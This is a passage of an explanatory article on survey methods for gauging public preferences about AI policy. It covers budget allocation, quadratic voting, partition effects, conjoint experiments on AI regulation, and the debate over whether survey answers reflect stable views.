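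Dividing a budget takes more effort than picking an option, but people seem to like it. *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023) had people try both ranking projects and dividing points between them, then asked how well each method let them express their preferences. Dividing points scored 7.63 out of 10 and ranking 6.06, and 75% preferred dividing points. *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023) timed several ballot formats and found that people were slowest when they ranked projects by value for money, with dividing points among the next slowest. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) cites earlier research in which choosing between programs was easier but dividing a fixed sum gave more detail about people's relative priorities.

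### Why the price of a vote matters

Suppose someone has 100 credits and values each vote for safety testing at 4, each vote for child protection at 2 and each vote for job protection at 1. If every vote costs one credit, her best choice is to spend all 100 on safety testing, because a vote for anything else is worth at most half as much to her. Her answer then shows only her first choice, as it would if she had picked one item from a list.

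In quadratic voting, where *v* votes cost *v*² credits, she should buy votes for testing until the credits for the next one would do more good elsewhere. If *a*, *b* and *c* are her votes for the three policies, she wants to make 4*a* + 2*b* + *c* as large as possible while keeping *a*² + *b*² + *c*² at 100. She does this by voting in proportion to the values, so *a* = 4*k*, *b* = 2*k* and *c* = *k*. Then 21*k*² = 100, so *k* is about 2.18.

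| Policy | Value of a vote | Votes at a constant price | Votes at quadratic prices | Credits at quadratic prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 4 | 100 | 8.7 | 76 |
| Child protection | 2 | 0 | 4.4 | 19 |
| Job protection | 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 5 |

The votes are in the ratio 4:2:1, like the values, but the credits are in the ratio 16:4:1. A pollster who published shares of credits would make her seem much more single-minded than she is.

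Surveys usually allow only whole votes, which makes one person's answer less precise. With 100 credits, she does equally well with 9, 4 and 1 votes, with 8, 5 and 3, or with 9, 3 and 3. Rounding matters less in the average of a thousand people's answers.

People who divide 100 points don't usually calculate like this. Many probably use the points to describe how important each item is, and so spread them even though the price is constant. Cavaillé and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much of quadratic voting's advantage comes from its prices and how much from making people consider all the issues together. They suggest testing quadratic voting against a version with constant prices.

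Votes are harder to compare between people than within one person's ballot. The voter from earlier has an intensity of 0.2 on safety testing and 0.1 on everything else, while the neighbor has 0.7 on testing and 0.9 on abortion. If the survey has ten proposals and the neighbor has no view on the other eight, the first voter's best strategy is to give testing about 5.5 votes, and the neighbor's is to give it about 6.1. Their votes are nearly equal, although the neighbor cares more than three times as much. Everyone gets the same 100 credits, so quadratic voting measures how much people care about each proposal relative to the others on the list. People may leave credits unspent, but even someone with weak feelings about every proposal has little reason to.

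Adding up quadratic votes can also reverse a majority. If 70 people cast one vote each for an AI bill and 15 people cast five votes each against it, the bill loses by 75 votes to 70. Economists simulated elections using the views of two samples of Californians on four initiatives from 2016. Under quadratic voting and a related method, the minority side won in 30% to 35% of the simulations, but expected welfare was higher than under majority rule. A pollster who publishes only the vote total could therefore report that the public opposes an AI bill that most people support.

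### Do quadratic votes predict what people do?

Cavaillé and colleagues ran the best test of quadratic voting in surveys, comparing people's answers with their behavior. In October 2018, they randomly assigned 3,551 US citizens from a probability-based panel to one of three formats, all covering the same ten issues, such as gun control, abortion and a $15 minimum wage.

One group used a rating scale from −3 (oppose a great deal) to +3 (favor a great deal). A second group used the same scale and also rated how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied the two answers to get scores from −15 to +15. The third group got 100 credits for quadratic voting.

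The researchers then told all respondents that 40 of them would win $100 and asked how much of it they would donate, if they won, to one of four groups working for or against gun control or immigration. Winners would keep the rest. The chance of winning was only about 1 in 100, so promising $50 cost about 50 cents on average. The researchers later learned that they could not legally use their research funds for political donations, so the winners received the full $100. Respondents did not know this when they chose, so it should not have affected their answers.

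Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents did two more tasks. In one, they could write comments on real bills about abortion and the minimum wage. The researchers measured the length of the comments and sent them to the Senate committees reviewing the bills. In the other, respondents decided how much lottery money to give to a political independent, and could change the amount after learning that this person supported immigration and opposed gun control. Few respondents agreed with both positions, so most had to decide which one mattered more to them.

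For each format, the researchers calculated how much behavior changed between the lowest and highest possible answers. The table shows how much larger that change was than with the rating scale alone, in standard deviations of the behavior. The 95% margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Behavior | Quadratic voting | Rating plus importance |
|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | +0.59 ± 0.27 | +0.20 ± 0.20 |
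| Donation on immigration | +0.37 ± 0.25 | +0.19 ± 0.20 |
| Length of comment on minimum wage | +0.03 ± 0.47 | +0.08 ± 0.37 |
| Length of comment on abortion | +0.68 ± 0.41 | +0.38 ± 0.33 |
| Money taken back from the independent, in dollars | +0.46 ± 0.67 | +0.39 ± 0.65 |
| Money taken back, as a share of the first gift | +0.98 ± 0.73 | +0.38 ± 0.65 |

The standard deviation of gun-related donations was $33.50. The predicted difference in donations between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters of gun control was therefore about $20 larger with quadratic voting than with the rating scale. Adding the importance question to the rating scale made the difference about $7 larger. For abortion, quadratic voting added about 61 characters to the difference in comment length, and the importance question added about 34.

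Quadratic voting was the most consistent of the three formats, but it did not clearly outperform the others on every measure. According to the article, its coefficients were at least twice those of the rating scale on all four later measures, but the article's table shows almost no difference for the minimum wage. On the two donation measures combined, the importance question outperformed the rating scale by more than chance would easily explain, and quadratic voting did better still. On the later measures, which had about half as many respondents, the difference between quadratic voting and the importance question could have been due to chance.

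Quadratic voting would also tend to show a larger difference between the ends of its scale even if it predicted behavior no better than the rating scale. On the gun control question, many people gave the highest rating, while very few cast seven votes for anything, so people at the top of the quadratic scale are rarer and more committed than those who chose "favor a great deal." Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that noise rose along with the signal, which kept the ratio between them roughly stable. The gain from quadratic voting is that it separates people whom the rating scale groups together at the top, and those who cast more votes do donate more.

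The practical drawbacks of quadratic voting were modest. Respondents spent about as long on it as on the ratings with importance questions, and less time on the ratings alone. The quadratic group also had to watch a 90-second video explaining the method. Six percent of that group dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups, and the total loss of data, including duplicates, was 10% compared with 4%. The researchers found no sign that people of a particular party or ideology were more likely to drop out.

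Quadratic voting also showed more clearly who had a personal stake in a policy. Almost everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women on the rating scale, so the ratings did little to distinguish the people who cared most. With quadratic voting, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes for equal pay. An AI survey could use quadratic voting to test whether people in jobs that AI may soon replace care more about job protection than people who merely approve of it.

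The same survey shows that a vote budget can reveal different priorities among people who lean the same way. About eight in ten respondents opposed neither paid parental leave nor a cap on federal spending. Within this group, about a third of Republicans and a third of Democrats cast three or more votes for parental leave, but 55% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats did so for the spending cap. Someone who cared equally about all ten issues would cast about three votes on each. The importance question did not pick up the party difference on the spending cap.

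Cavaillé and colleagues expect the largest gains on highly politicized issues, where people may exaggerate out of loyalty to their party, and say an importance question might be enough for other issues. AI may be one of those other issues for now. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that AI was not a polarized issue, although the parties differed somewhat. A pollster who doesn't have time for a video could therefore start by adding "How important is this to you personally?" to existing questions about AI policy.

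It is less clear that policymakers would act differently on quadratic results. In a pilot in Brisbane, Australia, reported in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias gave city councillors summaries of residents' views on ten issues, based on either quadratic voting or ratings. Councillors' votes followed residents' views about equally closely in both groups. When support among residents was 10 points higher, support among councillors was about 7 points higher (slopes of 0.74 and 0.71). The study covered only about 25 councillors, so it could easily have missed a real difference. It also had no group without survey results, so it can't show that either summary influenced anyone.

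### When more spending means less of something else

Budget questions are useful partly because people want more of most things when cost isn't mentioned. In *Fiscal policy preferences, trade-offs, and support for social investment*, Bremer and Busemeyer (2022) ask why social investment, which includes spending on education and childcare, is broadly popular but politically difficult to carry out. Using survey data from eight Western European countries, they examine whether part of the explanation is what governments would have to give up to pay for it.

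Split-sample experiments in Europe have found similar effects. For example, reducing public debt becomes less popular when the question mentions the spending cuts or tax increases needed to do it. In an online experiment on the US budget, people made significantly different spending choices when they had to decide on spending and taxes together than when they considered spending alone, but their tax choices changed much less. Similarly, a voter who wants a bigger budget for testing AI models might support a smaller increase if the money came from her state's schools.

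Asking people to draw up a whole budget makes the costs clear, but the task is difficult. The political scientist Adam Bonica had respondents allocate spending in detail across the range of things a government pays for. Few people know what a government spends on most of these, let alone what an extra billion would buy. Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment*, tried to make the task easier without oversimplifying the budget. In a design like theirs, respondents judge randomly varied budgets instead of writing their own.

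Unfamiliar amounts would cause the same problem in an AI budget. Most people don't know whether $48 million is a lot for safety testing. They can still say testing deserves more than job protection, but the exact figure is partly a guess, so a legislator should not copy it into a spending bill.

### One line or three

People who are unsure how to divide money tend to spread it evenly over whatever categories they see. The psychologist Craig Fox and colleagues studied this tendency in experiments and call it partition dependence, because the result depends on how the options are partitioned. Splitting a category into several lines raises its total share, even though people can give each line as little as they like.

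Suppose a survey lists four ways to spend an AI budget: AI safety, child protection, job protection and support for AI companies. Someone who divides the budget evenly gives AI safety 25%. Another version replaces the AI safety line with three lines, for testing models before release, research on controlling AI, and preventing AI-assisted attacks. Someone who divides the budget evenly now gives safety 50%, because it has three of the six lines.

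Most people will land somewhere between an even split and their own view. If *w* is the weight they put on the even split, then

reported share = (1 − *w*) × own share + *w* × (safety lines ÷ all lines).

For someone who really wants to give AI safety 30%, the results are as follows.

| Weight on the even split | AI safety as one line of four | AI safety as three lines of six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
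| 0.5 | 27.5% | 40% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% |

With a weight of one half, the longer list raises AI safety's share from 27.5% to 40%. An advocacy group could get either result without using slanted wording. But each of the three AI safety lines gets only about 13%, which may well be less than child protection got on the shorter list. Someone who wanted to make AI safety look unimportant could use the longer list and report the lines separately.

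A pollster could measure the effect by giving each version to half of the sample. Under this model, the difference between the two results is *w* × (50% − 25%). A gap of 12.5 points means that *w* is 0.5, and the formula gives the original 30%. This calculation treats the whole difference as error, which may overstate the error. Some people might not have thought of AI-assisted attacks until they read the longer list, and might then sincerely want to spend more on safety. A pollster could also ask people to divide the money in two stages, first between broad areas and then within each, but someone still has to choose the broad areas.

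Quadratic voting has a similar problem, even with people who have no tendency to split their budget evenly across items. A respondent who sets aside 36 credits for AI safety can buy 6 votes if it is a single item. If it is three items, she can spend 12 credits on each and buy about 3.5 votes apiece, or more than 10 in total. The first vote on each item takes 1 credit and later votes take more, so dividing the same credits evenly among three items multiplies the cause's votes by √3, or about 1.7. Cavaillé and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet tested how the choice of items affects the votes.

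### Has anyone asked the public to divide an AI budget?

No published survey appears to have asked the general public to divide money or points between AI risks, kinds of AI safety research or regulators. Fathom came fairly close in 2026 by attaching costs to principles and making people choose between them, but it did not give them a budget.

A few studies have used quadratic voting to decide how AI systems should behave. In one set of online experiments, people with disabilities and people from the Global South used either quadratic voting or rankings to answer questions such as how image generators should deal with stereotypes. In another, 114 people considered how language models should interpret politically sensitive videos, and some used quadratic voting. These studies show that people can use the method on fairly technical AI questions. Their samples weren't designed to represent a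 country's population, and the studies don't compare public policies.

Most of the work on where AI safety money should go has relied on specialists. To guide philanthropists and government agencies, *Expert Survey* (2025) asked experts in AI or related fields which technical problems to work on to most reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Experts can judge better than the public which research is promising, but they have no special claim to decide how much safety research is worth compared with protecting jobs.

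Economists have instead estimated what a society should be willing to pay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, it could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending partly on how well the spending works. The estimate assumes that people value avoiding AI risk as they do ordinary risks, which a survey of voters could test.

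A question with a fixed total would not show how much people want to spend on AI. Someone who thinks the government should spend nothing on AI and someone who wants to spend 5% of GDP both have to divide the same $100 million, and they might divide it identically. A pollster could fix this by adding options to return the money to taxpayers or spend it on health care or schools. The answers would then show both how much people want to spend on AI and how they would divide that money within AI policy.

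## What does a conjoint experiment reveal about preferences for AI rules?

In December 2025, the 14,239 people in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Proposals to protect people's safety won 56% of the time, and proposals to promote innovation won 44%. This gap of about 12 points measures something different from the Fox News poll result, in which 80% of US voters chose safety over innovation.

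A conjoint experiment measures how much each feature of a proposal affects people's choices. It does not directly show how many people prefer each one, and its results can favor a feature that most people oppose.

### One pair of proposals

Three of the nine pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Respondents first read a few lines on the benefits and risks of each use. For policing, the benefits were efficiency and security, and the risks were bias, over-policing and loss of privacy. Then they saw tables like this one:

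| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Respondents had to pick one of two proposals and rate both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). A single choice does not show whether a respondent wanted safety, government control or national rules. The researchers therefore varied these features at random across 128,151 pairs, so safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from the government or to apply nationally. If respondents chose safety proposals more often, the safety objective must be the reason.

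The method's main attraction is that it separates the features in this way. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto point out in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* that classical survey experiments cannot identify which parts of a complex option influence people.

### Converting 12 points into a share of choices

The marginal mean of a feature is the average outcome for all the proposals that have it. If *Y* is 1 when a respondent picks a proposal and 0 otherwise, then

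marginal mean of safety = average of *Y* over all safety proposals = 56.3%.

The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in a proposal's chance of winning when one of its features switches and everything else stays the same:

AMCE of safety = average of [*Y*(safety, rest) − *Y*(innovation, rest)].

Here "rest" stands for the proposal's other two features and all three features of its rival. In this experiment, every feature was equally common and the features varied independently within a proposal, so the AMCE is the difference between two marginal means, 56.3% − 43.8% = 12.5 points. The other two gaps, which favored government authorities over technology firms and international rules over national ones, were each 2.9 points, about a quarter as large.

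These gaps understate how often safety beats innovation, because in many pairs both proposals had the same objective. When two safety proposals meet, one wins and one loses, which pulls the marginal mean toward 50%. The survey never paired a proposal with its exact copy, so each of the eight possible proposals had seven possible rivals, four of which had the other objective. If *s* is safety's share of the pairs that differ on the objective, then

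56.3% = (3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × *s*),

which makes *s* about 61%. (With fully independent draws, only half of the pairs would differ on the objective, and the same gap would mean about 62%.) By the same calculation, government authorities and international rules each won about 53% of the pairs in which they had an opponent.

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting this kind of share, which they call a choice-level marginal mean, partly because it is easier to understand. It would keep readers from mistaking the 12 points for the margin between two camps, which was 22 points among pairs that offered a choice between safety and innovation.

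Even the 61% is not comparable with the June 2026 result, in which 78% chose guardrails and 8% chose no regulation. All eight proposals in the conjoint experiment were regulations of some kind, so nobody could choose no regulation. The proposals' other two features also gave people reasons to pick an innovation proposal, and there was no "not sure" option. The 61% is also an average for seven countries, and the American figure is 65%.

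### Permissive ratings and selective choices

The same respondents seem much easier to please when they rate proposals. On a 7-point scale where 4 means "neither support nor oppose," safety proposals averaged about 4.7 and innovation proposals about 4.5. Lundgren and Tallberg's regression predicts an average of about 4.5 for even the least popular combination, national rules from technology firms to promote innovation, and 4.8 for the most popular, international rules from governments to protect safety.

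A legislator might conclude from the ratings alone that the public would accept any of the eight proposals, but from the choices alone that people insist on safety.

Comparing each respondent's choices with their ratings would help settle this. If many respondents rated both proposals in a pair the same, the forced choice made them pick one when they had little or no preference. Counting these ties would show how much of the 61% comes from people who cared about the outcome.

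### Seven countries, three uses of AI

The seven-country average hides large differences between countries. The first three columns give the gap in percentage points, and a dagger (†) marks gaps that could easily be due to chance. The last column converts the safety gap into safety's share of the pairs that differed on the objective.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national | Safety's share |
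|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4† | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0† | 7.0 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 | 58% |
| India | 3.0† | 1.6† | 5.4 | 53% |
| China | 1.3† | 10.5 | −4.0 | 51% |

Each country counts about equally in the overall gap of 12.5 points. If countries counted by population, the gap would be about 5 points, because India and China have small safety gaps and more than three-quarters of the seven countries' people. Without survey weights, the gaps in both countries become statistically significant but remain small. The weighted Indian figures are especially imprecise because some respondents counted 17 times as much as the average one, to make up for a shortage of less educated people on the panel.

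The overall gap between government and firms is small partly because countries disagreed. Chinese respondents clearly preferred government rules, while Brazilians leaned toward technology firms. Preferences also depended on what AI was used for. Respondents had no clear preference between government and firms for the workplace, but they favored government by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. International rules did best for warfare, with a lead of 5 points.

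Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current approaches to AI governance often don't match public preferences, and that the US approach matches them least. For American respondents, the mismatch is mostly about the objective of the rules. They showed no clear preference between national and international rules and only a slight preference for government over firms, so the mismatch is weak evidence that Americans want an international AI regulator.

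Across the seven countries, safety mattered less to respondents who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job. Its effect on their choices was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of the three. Policymakers who judge public opinion by the people they work with may therefore underestimate how much safety matters to everyone else.

### Choosing which algorithm to ban

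*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) describes an earlier conjoint experiment about AI systems instead of rules. It showed 932 people surveyed in 2019 in Germany, the UK, Chile, China and India five pairs of algorithms that varied in seven features, including job losses, job creation, privacy and discrimination. Respondents chose which algorithm in each pair the government should prohibit.

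The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to an algorithm's probability of being prohibited, compared with an algorithm without that feature. A dagger again marks results that chance could easily explain.

| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7† |
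| Collects private data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3† | +9† | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4† | +2† |

In the text, the unemployment risk fell on the respondent and people like them. (The Indian figure is for a "somewhat high" risk.) The new jobs would benefit society as a whole, yet they offset most or all of the risk's effect. Reactions to jobs were fairly similar across countries, while privacy and discrimination mattered most in Germany and the UK.

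Ehret also predicted how people would react to algorithms with particular combinations of features. In every country, an algorithm with the worst ethical features was at least as likely as the average one to draw support for prohibition, even if it created jobs and threatened none. An ethically sound algorithm that put jobs at risk and created none was no more likely than average to draw such support.

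Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, which fixed the average chance of prohibition at 50%, so the experiment can't show whether people want to ban many algorithms or none. The samples were small, with fewer than 200 people per country on average, and came from opt-in online panels. The Indian sample was mostly young, urban and male. The country differences are therefore less reliable than those in the 2025 experiment.

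*Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2023) surveyed Germans about both binding rules and softer measures such as information and incentives. It found moderate to strong support for government regulation of AI's transparency and energy use. People with less trust in technology companies were less willing to rely on soft measures, but no more likely to demand binding ones. The survey was not a conjoint experiment, and respondents could support both kinds of measure. A conjoint experiment that included "binding" and "voluntary" as alternatives would show how much that difference affects respondents' choices.

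### Can innovation win when most people prefer safety?

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. Suppose 60% of the public prefers safety to innovation as the objective of AI rules, but cares more about who regulates and considers the objective only when both proposals have the same regulator. The other 40% prefers innovation and decides on the objective first. The AMCE can then favor innovation even though most people prefer safety.

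In half of the pairs that differ on the objective, both proposals have the same regulator, so everyone in the first group picks safety. In the other half, the first group picks the proposal with their preferred regulator, which is the safety proposal half of the time. The first group therefore chooses safety in 75% of these pairs, and the second group never does. Safety's overall share is 0.6 × 75% = 45%, so the AMCE favors innovation even though most people prefer safety.

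*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that an average marginal component effect (AMCE) can indicate the opposite of the true majority preference, even if every respondent is rational. The paper raises this objection against political scientists who interpret AMCEs as majority preferences.

*Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) reproduces the critics' example of five voters and four candidates. Three voters prefer both Republicans to both Democrats and, within each party, the man to the woman. The other two prefer both women to both men and, within each gender, the Democrat to the Republican. If every man runs against every woman, men win three of the four elections 3 to 2, and the Republican woman beats the Democratic man 5 to 0. Women get 11 of the 20 votes, and the AMCE favors them even though men win most of the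 elections.

Kirk Bansak and colleagues reply that the AMCE is still a meaningful summary of what voters want. They connect it to the Borda rule, a voting system in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it. In an election, the AMCE measures how a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. In the five-voter example, it correctly shows that being a woman brings in more votes.

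They also argue that the strength of a preference should count. Most people are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal, but a candidate's handedness would hardly affect an election. The AMCE for handedness would be close to zero, while a poll on handedness alone might find a large majority for right-handed candidates.

Both sides are right about the arithmetic and disagree mainly about which question matters. Researchers can use the AMCE to estimate whether adding a safety objective would make a package of AI rules more popular, but they need different evidence to claim that "most people prefer safety to innovation."

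In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, safety could win 61% of the pairs whether 48% of the public or nearly all of it prefers safety to innovation. The lower figure is possible if everyone who prefers safety decides on that feature first, while everyone who prefers innovation decides first on the regulator. If everyone preferred safety but used it only to break a tie on the other two features, safety would win about 62% of the pairs. Neither extreme is likely, but the average alone can't rule them out.

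A fairly simple way to narrow the range is to report how often safety won in pairs where the proposals differed only on the objective, as in an ordinary forced choice. About 18,300 pairs, or one-seventh of the total, should have been of this kind. In the example with the 60% majority, safety would win 60% of them, because even people who care most about the regulator would have to choose based on the objective. This share would be much more informative about the majority than the AMCE is.

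This works because the experiment had only three features with two options each. If each of Ehret's seven features had three options, only about 4 of the 4,660 pairs would have differed on privacy alone. Bansak and colleagues consider it essentially infeasible to use a conjoint experiment of typical size to estimate the share of people who prefer a feature.

### What the packages include

The choice of features can also change the result. In the example where safety wins 45% of the pairs, removing the regulator from the table would raise safety's share to 60% without changing anyone's views, assuming respondents did not imagine a regulator for themselves.

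The combinations matter for the same reason. If 90% of the rival proposals in a real debate had the same regulator, safety would win 57% of the pairs in that example instead of 45%. Conjoint experiments usually make every combination equally common, although politicians propose some far more often than others. Researchers can give realistic combinations more weight, but this requires someone to judge which combinations are realistic.

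Some randomly generated packages may also be hard to believe. A respondent might doubt that technology firms would write international rules mainly to protect the public, and pick the other proposal for that reason. Lundgren and Tallberg found little sign of such problems. The effect of safety was only about 1 point larger when the government made the rules than when technology firms did, which could be due to chance. Experiments with more features produce more strange combinations, so they need this check more.

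The range of options within a feature affects how important that feature looks. In Germany, collecting data without consent raised the chance of prohibition by 22 points, and a high risk of unemployment raised it by 15. This does not prove that Germans care more about privacy than about jobs, because unemployment might have had the larger effect if the worst job-related option had been certain dismissal instead of a high risk of unemployment.

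The seven-country experiment also treated safety and innovation as alternatives. No proposal could strengthen both, and none could be good for safety but very bad for innovation. A different design could vary them separately, for example by pairing strict or light safety tests with short or long delays for new products. Respondents could then choose strict tests with short delays, and researchers could estimate how long a delay respondents would accept in return for strict tests.

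Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals named no costs, such as higher prices or slower access to new medicines, and this is probably their most important omission. Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, presented arguments about AI regulation to large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, the UK and the US between April and August 2024. In most policy areas, arguments about the costs of regulation lowered support, and they had a larger effect than arguments about AI's risks or about alternatives to government regulation. Adding costs to Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals might not change which objective people prefer, but it could lower the ratings, which were already only slightly above neutral.

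### When people change their answers

People often answer the same conjoint question differently a few minutes later. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published experiments with new respondents and showed them the first pair again at the end, with the left and right columns swapped. On average, people made the same choice 77% of the time, about halfway between random choice and perfect consistency. Across all their surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition.

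People answer simple, direct questions more consistently. In another survey, Clayton and colleagues asked people directly about their party and policy preferences and also gave them a conjoint experiment. When asked again about a week later, people gave the same answers to the direct questions between 87% and 97% of the time, compared with about 80% for the conjoint choices.

In the seven-country experiment, respondents chose the proposal in the first column in 56% of all pairs, which suggests that many people chose without a strong preference. This does not bias the results, because every feature appeared equally often in both columns. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made the measured preferences only slightly stronger.

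Clayton and colleagues correct for inconsistency by assuming that each person truly prefers one proposal in a pair but reports the wrong one with probability *τ*. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

share of matching answers = (1 − *τ*)² + *τ*².

If 77% of the answers match, *τ* is about 13%. Errors shrink every AMCE toward zero:

measured AMCE = (1 − 2*τ*) × true AMCE.

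With this value of *τ*, the effect of safety would rise from 12.5 points to about 17. In pairs that differ on the objective, safety's share would rise from 61% to 65%, and from 65% to 70% among Americans. That would close about a third of the gap between the American figure and the 80% in the Fox News poll.

Respondents in the seven-country experiment may have been more or less consistent than this. The effect would be about 18 points at 73% consistency and 16 points at 81%, the lowest and highest rates in the eight experiments with repeated questions. Clayton and colleagues also offer a way to estimate consistency when nobody saw the same pair twice. They look at how often people's answers matched depending on how many features differed between tasks, then extend the trend to tasks with no differences. In the eight experiments, these estimates were close to the rates measured with repeated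 questions.

Correction is especially important when comparing groups, because some answer less consistently than others. Clayton and colleagues often found lower consistency among younger people and men. Suppose safety has a measured effect of 10 points among older people, who repeat 80% of their choices, and 9 points among younger people, who repeat 70%. The corrected effects are about 13 and 14 points, so the effect is now larger among younger people. In the eight experiments, correction increased about 82% of the differences between groups, reduced 12% and reversed 5%.

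If some people have no true preference, the correction makes the public look more decided than it is, as with random answers to ranking questions. The 17-point figure may describe what people would choose if they had clear views, while the 12.5-point figure is closer to the choices they make now. Even consistent answers may differ from what people do in practice, so researchers have also compared conjoint results with real votes in Switzerland.

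### Ranking the packages

*Ranked-choice conjoint experiments* (Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis, 2026) proposes asking people to rank more than two packages. Ranking four packages reveals which one a person prefers in each of six pairs, while choosing between two reveals this for only one pair. Researchers can estimate AMCEs from these pairs in the usual way.

In one experiment, 2,837 people judged two, four or six fictional candidates for the US House of Representatives at a time. The estimated effects of the candidates' features were very similar in all three groups. With four candidates, the standard errors were 42% smaller than with two, an improvement that would otherwise take about three times as many respondents. With six candidates, they were 55% smaller than with two.

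People who ranked more than two candidates contradicted themselves more often. When the researchers later showed two of the candidates again, 13% of people in the two-candidate group reversed their earlier choice, compared with about 22% in the other two groups. Adding a new candidate to a pair also changed the order of the original two for 19% of people in the two-candidate group and 25% in the six-candidate group. Excluding these people hardly changed the estimates. Robinson and colleagues recommend showing four packages at a time for most purposes.

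Ranking worked less well for policy. In the other experiment, people judged federal budgets that increased, reduced or maintained spending in five areas. When the total number of budgets was the same, ranking three at a time gave standard errors 13% smaller than choosing between two. But ranking took people more than two minutes longer, and their answers were no better at predicting their opinion of another budget. Packages of AI rules are probably more like budgets than candidates, since few people are used to comparing them.

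Even a more precise AMCE cannot show whether most people prefer safety, but a complete ranking of Lundgren and Tallberg's eight proposals could show whether each respondent does. Someone who puts all four safety proposals at the top prefers safety and cares about it most. Someone who puts all four government proposals at the top, but ranks safety above innovation whenever the other features match, also prefers safety but cares more about who regulates. Robinson and colleagues tested no more than six proposals at once, so a pollster would first need to check whether people can rank eight consistently.

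## Do the answers reflect views that people hold and act on?

Researchers can correct conjoint results for inconsistent answers and rankings for random answers, but these corrections make sense only if respondents have a preference that the survey failed to record. On a subject as new as AI policy, some respondents may have no preference until someone asks them.

### Two accounts of a survey answer

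On the measurement account, people already hold views, and a survey answer is the view plus some error. A bad format adds more error than a good one, but both measure the same thing. On the construction account, many people form a view while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. The format then helps create the view, and no format can recover what these people thought beforehand.

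The political scientist Philip Converse started the debate in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. People's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the longer gap should have weakened the link. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views and that the rest answered almost at random, giving what he called non-attitudes.

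Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions. Once he allowed for measurement error, people's views looked far more stable.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a middle position in 1992. In their theory, most people have considerations both for and against a policy, and answer from the few that come to mind. Suppose a voter has six thoughts about safety testing for AI, four in favor and two against. If three of them come to mind at random and she goes with the majority, she will support testing 80% of the time. Now suppose the question mentions that testing could lead to job losses, and this becomes one of the three thoughts she considers. She will then support testing only if the other two are both favorable, which happens 40% of the time, half as often as before, even though her own six thoughts haven't changed.

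The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues showed that question format can even reverse a preference. Most people choose an 8-in-9 chance of winning $4 over a 1-in-9 chance of winning $40, but when asked to price each bet, most put the higher price on the riskier one. Choosing draws attention to the odds, and pricing draws attention to the dollars. Neither answer is obviously the true preference. A voter who rates AI safety highly but gives it a small share of a budget may also be responding to what each format emphasizes.

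The evidence does not support either account for every person and issue. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2019), in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, cite recent work finding that a substantial part of people's issue positions was stable over time, though the positions often followed no common ideology. Answers about AI policy are probably constructed more often than answers about abortion or taxes, because people have had less time to think about AI policy and have fewer politicians to take cues from.

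### Opinions on laws that do not exist

The clearest demonstration of non-attitudes comes from questions about invented laws. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had one. The Washington Post repeated the question with a national sample in 1995, and 43% took a side.

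Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people about real bills that almost nobody had heard of. About 30% gave an opinion when the question did not mention "don't know", and about 10% did when it was mentioned. People guessed from a bill's name what it would do and based their opinion on that guess, so the answers were not purely random.

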